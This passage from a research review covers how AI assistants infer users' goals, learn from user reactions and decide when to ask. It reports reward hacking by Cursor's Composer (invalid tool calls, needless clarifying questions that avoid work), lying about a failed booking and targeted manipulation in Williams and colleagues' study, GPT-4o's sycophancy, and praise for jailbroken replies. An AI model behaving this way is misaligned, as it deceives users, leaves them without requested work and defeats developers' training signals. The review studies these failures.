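Participants found the insights much deeper but slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with nine participants the study could easily have missed a real difference.

For each of 35 tasks, a second group of 12 people rated actions an assistant might take based on the insights and actions based only on facts about the task. For a student preparing a PhD presentation, the facts led to an outline, while the insights led to a list of questions the committee might ask. Both kinds of action scored 4.87 out of 7 for immediate usefulness, but those based on insights scored higher for meeting participants' underlying needs (4.60 versus 3.84).

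When participants disputed an insight, the system had often identified their actions correctly but misjudged what they meant. One man agreed that cooking with friends competed with his research but didn't accept that this was a problem. A student said some of the insights about her were true only of the week the system had watched, which was her spring break. A third participant disagreed that she browsed social media and booked personal appointments because she felt under pressure at work.

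Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, built a system called Tempo that lets people correct such mistakes. Tempo groups what appears on the screen into actions, actions into broader activities, and activities into *strivings*, a term from psychology for aims that a person keeps pursuing. For example, checking the cost of living in another city and messaging a partner about schools there are both part of the activity of planning a move. The striving behind it might be to build a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a place where the person no longer feels they belong.

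The screen may not show which it is, so Tempo also uses what people say about themselves. They first answer 12 questions about their lives and what matters to them. Later they can rewrite, merge or delete strivings and move activities between them. The software prevents later updates from undoing these changes.

The researchers recruited 19 people, and 14 of them produced enough data in a week of using their own laptops. Participants rated 80% of Tempo's strivings positively for accuracy, compared with 79% for a version without the 12 answers and 79% for a version that also lacked the intermediate levels. The accuracy ratings therefore provide little evidence about which design is better.

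The versions differed on other ratings. With the 12 answers, 87% of strivings got a positive rating for capturing something that mattered to the person, compared with 73% without the answers. The intermediate levels made the strivings more representative as a set. Even so, when participants rated whether the whole set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they did, Tempo averaged only 0.57 on a scale from −3 to +3. The version without either feature averaged 0.07.

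The 12 answers helped because people told the system something it hadn't learned by watching. But the answers could also mislead it. One participant complained that they made Tempo read too much into mundane actions, and another objected that they were not moving into software engineering. Participants also found that Tempo had grouped unrelated activities because they happened around the same time.

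The paper's first author had a similar problem. Tempo inferred from messages about ethics approval and the logistics of a paper that the author was trying to build professional visibility. When the author deleted that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of the strivings.

People could correct a striving more easily when they could trace it back through activities and actions to the screenshots. With that view, 93% said they could understand why the system had produced each striving, compared with 43% with the screenshots alone, although the two views showed different strivings. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but couldn't fix it because they didn't know what the right one was, and wanted Tempo to suggest alternatives.

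*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) describes a more cautious way to read a screen. Its model compares the screenshots before and after each event but may use the later one only to establish what changed, not to infer what the person had meant to do.

### Gaze and facial expressions

Horvitz and colleagues were exploring gaze tracking in 1998 because it could show which part of the screen a user was attending to. A more recent test suggests gaze may add only a little. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 chess players each play a game with an AI partner. On each turn, either the player or the AI chose the type of piece, and the other chose the move. The player decided which role to take, and the researchers tried to predict when the player would switch roles.

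A webcam tracked players' eyes, and the data also included timing, the position on the board and earlier choices. The 2026 revision of the paper reports results for the 20 players with usable gaze data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for turns with a switch and turns without one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 60% |
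| Board position | 57% |
| Gaze, timing and earlier choices, with basic facts about the game | 56% |
| Gaze and timing | 54% |
| Timing and earlier choices, with basic facts about the game | 51% |

On another measure, of how well a model ranks likely switches above unlikely ones, gaze and timing scored 0.51, where chance is 0.5. Players' eyes roamed more before a switch, but the difference, though statistically significant, was small compared with the variation from turn to turn. Software that estimated surprise from players' faces found no significant difference.

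Knowing that a player is about to switch also doesn't reveal why. In interviews, some players said they chose the piece themselves to keep the AI from losing a good one. Others let the AI choose to save time, and one did so to see whether the AI would notice a piece in danger.

### Does a correct prediction or a user's agreement reveal the goal?

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call this difficulty the *inversion problem*, a term Zhao and colleagues adopt. An algorithm models what people do when it should be working backwards from their behaviour to what they think and want. LongNAP's score measures only whether the predicted actions match the real ones. Even a higher score would not show that the system had identified a person's goals because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is still consistent with many different goals.

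The studies of GUMs, insights and strivings avoid part of this problem by asking people whether the inferences are right. But people tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as uniquely true of them (the *Barnum effect*). Participants in the email study, for example, confirmed that they valued their privacy and knew investments could lose money, which most people would say about themselves.

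Agreement is even weaker evidence when the inferred goals are flattering. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they found the strivings validating. Researchers could estimate this effect by including statements about other participants and counting how many people accept them as their own. None of the three studies reports such a test. Without one, the nearly identical accuracy ratings for all three versions of Tempo could mean that all three were accurate or that participants rated generously.

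Being watched can also change the behaviour a system is trying to learn from. One of Tempo's participants worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp. A system that watched them that week might learn more about how they wanted to behave than about how they usually do.

The participants in these studies are also unusual. Overlapping teams at Stanford University ran the studies of GUMs, LongNAP, insights and strivings. They recruited participants mostly through word of mouth and university channels, except for LongNAP's phone users. Gumbo's five users were all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of those acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed it for someone they didn't trust. People who would refuse to have their screens recorded are missing from all of these studies, and they may behave differently or object to different inferences.

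A system that watches only a person's screen also misses much of their life. Tempo's participants said that relationships and health were central to their goals, but little of either appeared on their laptops. If Friday's guest mentioned over coffee that they were vegetarian, the system would have no record of it.

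## What do users' reactions teach a model, and when do they mislead?

After the assistant books the steakhouse, the user may type "somewhere vegetarian, please", rephrase the request, cancel the table without comment, or say thanks and go to dinner. These reactions can contain details that the request left out. The assistant can use them immediately to fix the booking. A developer can also collect millions of them to train the next version of the model, and then one person's reaction affects what everyone else gets.

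### How a reaction becomes a training signal

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts complaints into four types, following earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The user may rephrase the request, point out that the answer is wrong, say how to correct it, or ask for something it left out. Praise is a separate category. Software can also record wordless reactions, such as whether the user accepts a suggestion, keeps an edit or closes the window.

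Training needs numbers, so the developer has to decide what each reaction is worth. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a simple example. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

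0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore.

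When people react in words, something has to interpret their reactions before a model can learn from them. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) used the model itself to do this. Paid participants described three to five abstract shapes out of a set of ten, and a model with 8 billion parameters had to select them. After each round of about 330 games, a copy of the model from before any retraining went back through the conversations and classified whether each of the person's messages approved of the previous selection. The researchers then retrained the model on the approved selections. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%.

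Chen and colleagues attribute this to people expressing approval and frustration in much the same way whatever the task, so a model can recognise a complaint about a task it can't yet do. The game also suited the method unusually well because each participant had a fixed goal, saw every selection immediately and couldn't win without correcting the model's mistakes.

### What people say to assistants in practice

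Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first for feedback in 109 real conversations from two public collections. The LMSYS collection comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, it appeared in 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat. Most of the feedback was negative.

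These shares probably overstate how common feedback is in everyday use. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, and a conversation may reach a fifth message because the earlier answers were poor. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports very different figures for 535,737 exchanges between senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, the engineers' messages were 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A language model labelled the messages and was told to choose "neutral" when in doubt, so the negative and positive shares may be too low.

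Both studies found that praise is rare. A satisfied user usually moves on to the next request, but so does a user who has given up, and the conversation record may not show which happened.

Automatic labelling is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none. Their larger analysis relied on automatic labels, so its results are less certain.

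That analysis suggests that praise is a poor guide to which answers a model should imitate. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. Many of the praised LMSYS requests were attempts at *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to break its own safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow specific, well-written requests. The jailbreakers' praise may be accurate evidence that the model understood their intent, but not that it should have acted on it.

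Liu and colleagues then tested several ways of training on these conversations, using two older open models, Vicuna and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. The simplest, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. In the others, the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to learn from. The table shows the results of training on the WildChat data, as measured by two benchmarks: MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and more detailed requests from real users.

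| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, but written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

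Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on short questions but much worse results on detailed requests. Training Vicuna only on good and bad labels made it slightly worse on the detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users mostly say what they want, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow stated ones less closely.

Peng's distinction between public and private details suggests another explanation. If a user complains that a chart has no label on its y-axis, most other users would want the label too. But if the complaint is "she's vegetarian", training a model to answer the original dinner request with a vegetarian restaurant teaches it to choose one for everyone who asks for dinner. The experiment didn't separate the two kinds of complaint, so it can't show how much each contributed.

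### Cursor's Composer: training on live use

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people who are using it for work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), which the company published on 26 March. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person giving the instructions. Cursor therefore repeats the following steps:

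1. It releases a version of Composer and records how users respond to it.
2. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole loop takes about five hours. Speed matters because users' reactions are most informative about the version of the model they used. If the model has changed a lot by the time the data arrives, training may correct faults it no longer has and push other behaviours too far.

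Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints. Cursor is reporting on its own product and gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Both measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they show that Composer got better at producing those reactions, not necessarily that users got what they wanted.

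Cursor describes two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad scores. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

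The other involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a question involves no edit, so Composer learned to ask one whenever an edit looked risky. Tab similarly scores zero when it shows nothing. Tab's designers wanted it to stay silent in doubtful cases, whereas Composer's users had asked for work, and an unnecessary question left them without it. Cursor does want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but its reward function did not penalize needless questions. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

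Cursor argues that this behaviour is more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. That is plausible for failures that users notice. But a programmer may keep an edit for months without realising it contains a security flaw, and a measure of surviving edits would count it as a success.

### What happens when approval is the target

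Explicit ratings such as a thumbs-up, like implicit feedback, reflect only what the user knows at the time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far a model might exploit this weakness. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO over several rounds, using ratings from users simulated by another language model.

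In one of their scenarios, which is very close to the dinner request, a user asks for help with a booking and the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give a bad rating when the assistant told them about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through. In other cases it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

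Williams and colleagues also simulated conversations in which people talked about their problems. Some of these users, whose descriptions implied they were gullible, would approve of replies that encouraged them to take drugs or steal. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would barely show the change, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect it.

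Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training data improved the model's scores on the tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about the error, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

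The experiment used simulated users, who gave bad feedback because the researchers had told the simulator what such users were like. The researchers also call one of their other scenarios unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users who give such feedback would be enough for a model to learn the harmful behaviour. The models were small by current standards, although the behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

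A milder case involved real users five months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that memory of the user made the flattery worse in some cases. It reported no experiment separating these causes, so it isn't clear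 how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Users' approval had helped train sycophancy into the model, and it also misled OpenAI when the company decided whether to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. The automated tests looked good too, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

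The incident supports Williams and colleagues' general concern, but it isn't an example of targeting, because OpenAI describes a change in how the model treated people in general. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

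### When people use something more than they want to

Many products infer what users want from *engagement*, which means how much people use them, because people tend to return to things they like and the data costs almost nothing to collect. But for an assistant, high engagement can mean that it is serving the user badly. If booking dinner takes twelve messages, the user has engaged more than if the assistant had got it right the first time.

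*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several signals of this kind using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early chatbot. For each signal, a classifier trained to predict the user's reaction scored 20 candidate replies, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. When the signal was whether the user replied at all, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. People didn't prefer these messages to the ordinary chatbot's. This signal counts angry replies too, so a chatbot can do well on it by provoking people. When the signal was a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% of messages were controversial, and people did prefer them to the ordinary chatbot's.

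*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a platform can make this mistake even if it only wants its users to be happy. The paper begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by what people eat will refill it. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

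In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person looks at items on a platform one after another, and two parts of the mind decide when to stop. "System 1" is impulsive. After each item, it moves on to the next automatically with probability *p*, which they call the *moreishness* of the content. "System 2" is deliberate. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

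A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but system 1 continues for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 decides not to visit at all.

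Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5. The platform starts with content for which q is 0.8 and p is 0, and then tries some changes.

| Content | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6 items | 3.0 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 items | 1.5 |
| Very moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.7) | 7.3 items | 0.2 |
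| Slightly more moreish still (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 0 items | 0, because the user stays away |

The platform can measure how long a session lasts but not how much it benefits the user. Making the content more interesting lengthens the average session from five items to six, and so does making it more moreish, but the first change helps the user and the second harms them. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a service heavily and then delete their accounts.

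Moreishness isn't always harmful. Content that grabs people's attention may also be more enjoyable, in which case increasing both helps the user up to a point, then hurts them. So the platform needs to know what its content is like, and it can't learn that from session lengths alone.

In the model, system 2's wishes are what the person really wants. That is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but it is an assumption about which system's wishes count, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that assumptions of this kind can't be inferred from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues also did not estimate p, q or v for any real platform.

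### A test on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that Twitter users' engagement differs from their considered wishes. The study recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Participants saw both sets in random order and were asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

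Participants liked the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly better overall than those in the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18 standard deviations). The ranking also chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the service with this ranking than with the chronological list. Engagement was therefore a misleading guide to which political tweets people wanted to see, though not to which tweets they wanted overall.

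The effects are small, and participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Survey answers also have biases. For example, some people may enjoy an angry political tweet but prefer not to say so.

### Learning from what the complaint contains

A thumbs-down doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong, but a complaint in words often does. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use this that doesn't require anyone to label the complaint. They give the model the original request again, this time with the user's later message added, and check how the probability of each token in its earlier answer changes:

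Score of a token = log(probability with the later message / probability without it)

Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. When the complaint is added to the model's context, "YES" is still likely, but the words after it are not. If the probability of the next token falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its score is log(0.1), or about −2.3. A single bad rating for the whole reply would also have penalized the correct "YES".

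Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all five measures. For example, its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The smaller Qwen3 model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on a set of maths and coding problems. Neither Olmo model gained as much as two points on any measure. These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, methods and tests.

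This method can also teach the model to apply one user's circumstances to other users. If a user replies that the guest is vegetarian, the steakhouse's name would become less likely in hindsight, and training would make the model less likely to suggest it to other people too. The risk is smaller if each user has their own version of the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that models can adapt to individual preferences in this way, though their users were simulated. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines people's comments with their long-term conversation history and reports clear improvements for individual users, but these came from training on a fixed set of past conversations, not from continuous live training.

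Locating the stretch of work a user objected to can also help. The Qwen Team divided its engineers' sessions into stretches that had met with approval, rejection or neither. A model trained towards the approved stretches and away from the rejected ones scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same sessions. On the company's own benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% after ordinary training.

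Leaving out the rejected work lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because an agent does much competent work before reaching a result that the user rejects. Giving the rejected work slightly less weight than the rest raised the average to 44.4%. The data came from professional engineers, who can explain what is wrong with a piece of code better than most people could explain what is wrong with an answer about their health.

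### Waiting for the outcome

Users can only react to what they know. If a user thanks an assistant on Tuesday for booking a steakhouse for Friday, the thanks isn't evidence that the user's guest can eat there. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured how a model changes as it keeps learning from users' reactions. Very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night they trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. In most of the experiments, the task was shopping, and the user knew whether the purchase was right.

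One version of the judge was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. It mistook polite ways of giving up for satisfaction, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night's training. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, and ignores the reaction if not. For two weeks, four out of five models trained this way did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, even though few mistakes got through, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons, since the stricter judge accepted fewer attempts.

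In a second set of tasks, simulated customers could see their conversation with a service agent but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting reactions better would not have fixed this, because the customers didn't know anything was wrong.

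A signal that arrives after the outcome avoids this problem. Cursor's count of edits that survive in a project is a partial example, since it gives the programmer time to find mistakes. The company expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge finished work. It thinks this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It is adapting its training to suit, but hasn't yet reported results. Kongsilp's experiments suggest that having less feedback could matter, although the small models tested may need more examples than Composer would.

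### Asking people what they wanted

Developers can also ask users for a considered opinion instead of relying on what they do in the moment. Milli and colleagues estimated the effect by building a third list for each participant, of the ten tweets they had said they most wanted to see more of. This list contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking.

But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and participants saw fewer tweets by people they disagreed with. Asking people seems to have brought the list closer to what they wanted, which included hearing less from their opponents. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would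 welcome.

Few users answer surveys, so a platform would also have to predict everyone else's answers. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using a small amount of such extra data to work out which content is moreish and which is valuable, making users' behaviour easier to interpret.

The timing of a question may matter as much as its content. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet as people read it, so their study can't show whether the answers would have been different a day later. For a restaurant booking, the delay clearly matters, because on Saturday the user knows whether the guest had anything to eat. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither of its two statements on the GPT-4o update explains how it would measure that satisfaction.

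## When should a system ask, and what if the user has not decided?

A question before Friday's dinner could have revealed the guest's diet while there was still time to choose another restaurant, whereas a complaint afterward comes too late. But questions take effort to answer, and an assistant that checks every detail saves the user little work.

### Acting, asking and staying silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the decision to ask as a comparison of expected values. For each possible action, the system should multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. It should then choose the action with the highest total.

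Suppose the assistant is 76% sure that the user wants a vegetarian restaurant. A right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one −20. Asking subtracts 2 for the user's time and attention, but the assistant then knows for certain whether the user wants a vegetarian restaurant.

Acting: 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × (−20) = 2.8

Asking: 10 − 2 = 8

The assistant should ask. If *p* is its confidence, acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds 8 only when *p* is above 28/30, or about 93%.

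That threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake is. If the user reads the confirmation and can switch restaurants for 5 units of trouble, a wrong booking is still worth 5. Acting is then worth 8.8, so the assistant should book first and let the user correct it. Horvitz's twelve principles include limiting the harm from wrong guesses, and doing less when unsure instead of guessing precisely. Similarly, if the quiet Indian restaurant with a long vegetarian menu is worth 9 whatever the guest eats, booking it is better than asking.

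The user may also ignore the question or not know the answer. The assistant must then rely on its guess, which is worth 2.8. A useful answer adds 7.2 to that and asking subtracts 2, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a useful answer is above about 28%.

This assumes that the 76% is accurate. An assistant that wrongly puts its confidence at 95% will book without asking, expecting 8.5 but getting 2.8 on average. An assistant that treats every omission as a deliberate choice is likely to make this mistake.

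When the user hasn't requested anything, the system can also stay silent. Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. As the user opened each message, LookOut used a classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't determine the day, it showed the whole week.

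Suppose Friday's guest emails to suggest dinner, and the assistant can book a table, ask the user first, or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, a wanted booking 10, and an unwanted one −20. Asking subtracts 2 whatever the user answers. The probability that the user wants the assistant to book is *p*.

| Choice | Expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | Below 0.2 |
| Ask | 10p − 2 | Between 0.2 and 0.9 |
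| Book | 30p − 20 | Above 0.9 |

If the user is in a meeting and an interruption carries a penalty of 5, asking is best only between 0.5 and 0.75. The higher penalty narrows the range for asking because silence becomes better at the lower end and acting becomes better at the upper end. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up.

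Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before turning to their calendars, so LookOut waited longer to make its offer when a message was long. If the user didn't respond, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut's guesses were right.

### Training models to ask

The way assistants are usually trained does little to encourage them to ask questions. Raters mostly judge one reply at a time, and a question leaves the task undone, so a complete answer based on a guess will often score better than a question. Two projects tried to change this by rewarding questions based on the results they lead to.

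Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had GPT-4 invent 110 people with different backgrounds and tastes, and paired them with 550 everyday requests. For each pair used, GPT-4 wrote an ideal reply with that person's profile in view. The training then repeated these steps:

1. A small Mistral model, which couldn't see the profile, held ten short conversations with a simulated user, asking up to three questions in each.
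2. The researchers measured how probable the ideal reply became after each conversation.
3. They kept the best conversation and trained the model on the questions in it.

If a vegetarian wants a pasta recipe, for instance, asking about diet makes the model more likely to produce the ideal recipe, but asking about hobbies probably doesn't. After two rounds of training, the model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. A version trained only on questions became worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained the model on its own final replies.

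They checked whether the questions were drawing out personal details by swapping in a different person's answers. The ideal replies still became more probable over the rounds, but they stayed much less probable than with the right person's answers. This suggests that some of what the model learned to elicit was general information that would have helped almost anyone.

STaR-GATE's reward does not penalize a model for asking questions, and the researchers set the length of the conversations. So the method teaches a model which questions to ask but not when a question is worth asking.

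Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did include a cost. For each possible reply, their method simulates how the conversation might continue and scores the result. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A question earns a good score if the later turns go better because of it. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and compared it with the original, and with the original plus a prompt to ask questions. These are the results for the version they trained on live simulations with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies:

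| Task and measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents: similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two baselines, with absolute gains of 1.8 to 4 points. Engagement ratings rose far more, from 46 to 92 out of 100 on documents, but training had rewarded ratings of that kind.

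The user study is better evidence. When 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, those using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. A model that asks more can save people time overall, at least when they are writing documents.

### Do coding agents notice what is missing?

Software tasks are good for testing whether clarifying questions help, because researchers can remove details from a task and run the finished program to see whether it works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real software problems and had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions, cutting details such as error messages. Six models tried to solve the problems using the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who had the full version and answered questions.

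When the prompt required the models to ask questions, the answers helped all six. Success rose by up to 74% compared with the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it did with the full description, and Llama 3.1 did 54% as well.

The models were much worse at noticing that they needed to ask. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a random mixture of full and short descriptions and made questions optional. They used a neutral prompt, which mentioned that the model could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one, which described asking as critical to success.

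| Model | Failed to ask when needed: neutral | Asked needlessly: neutral | Failed to ask when needed: strong | Asked needlessly: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

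Encouraging models to ask mostly changed how often they asked, not how well they told the two kinds of description apart. Llama went from asking about half the time to nearly always, while DeepSeek asked less. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may have missed later ones.

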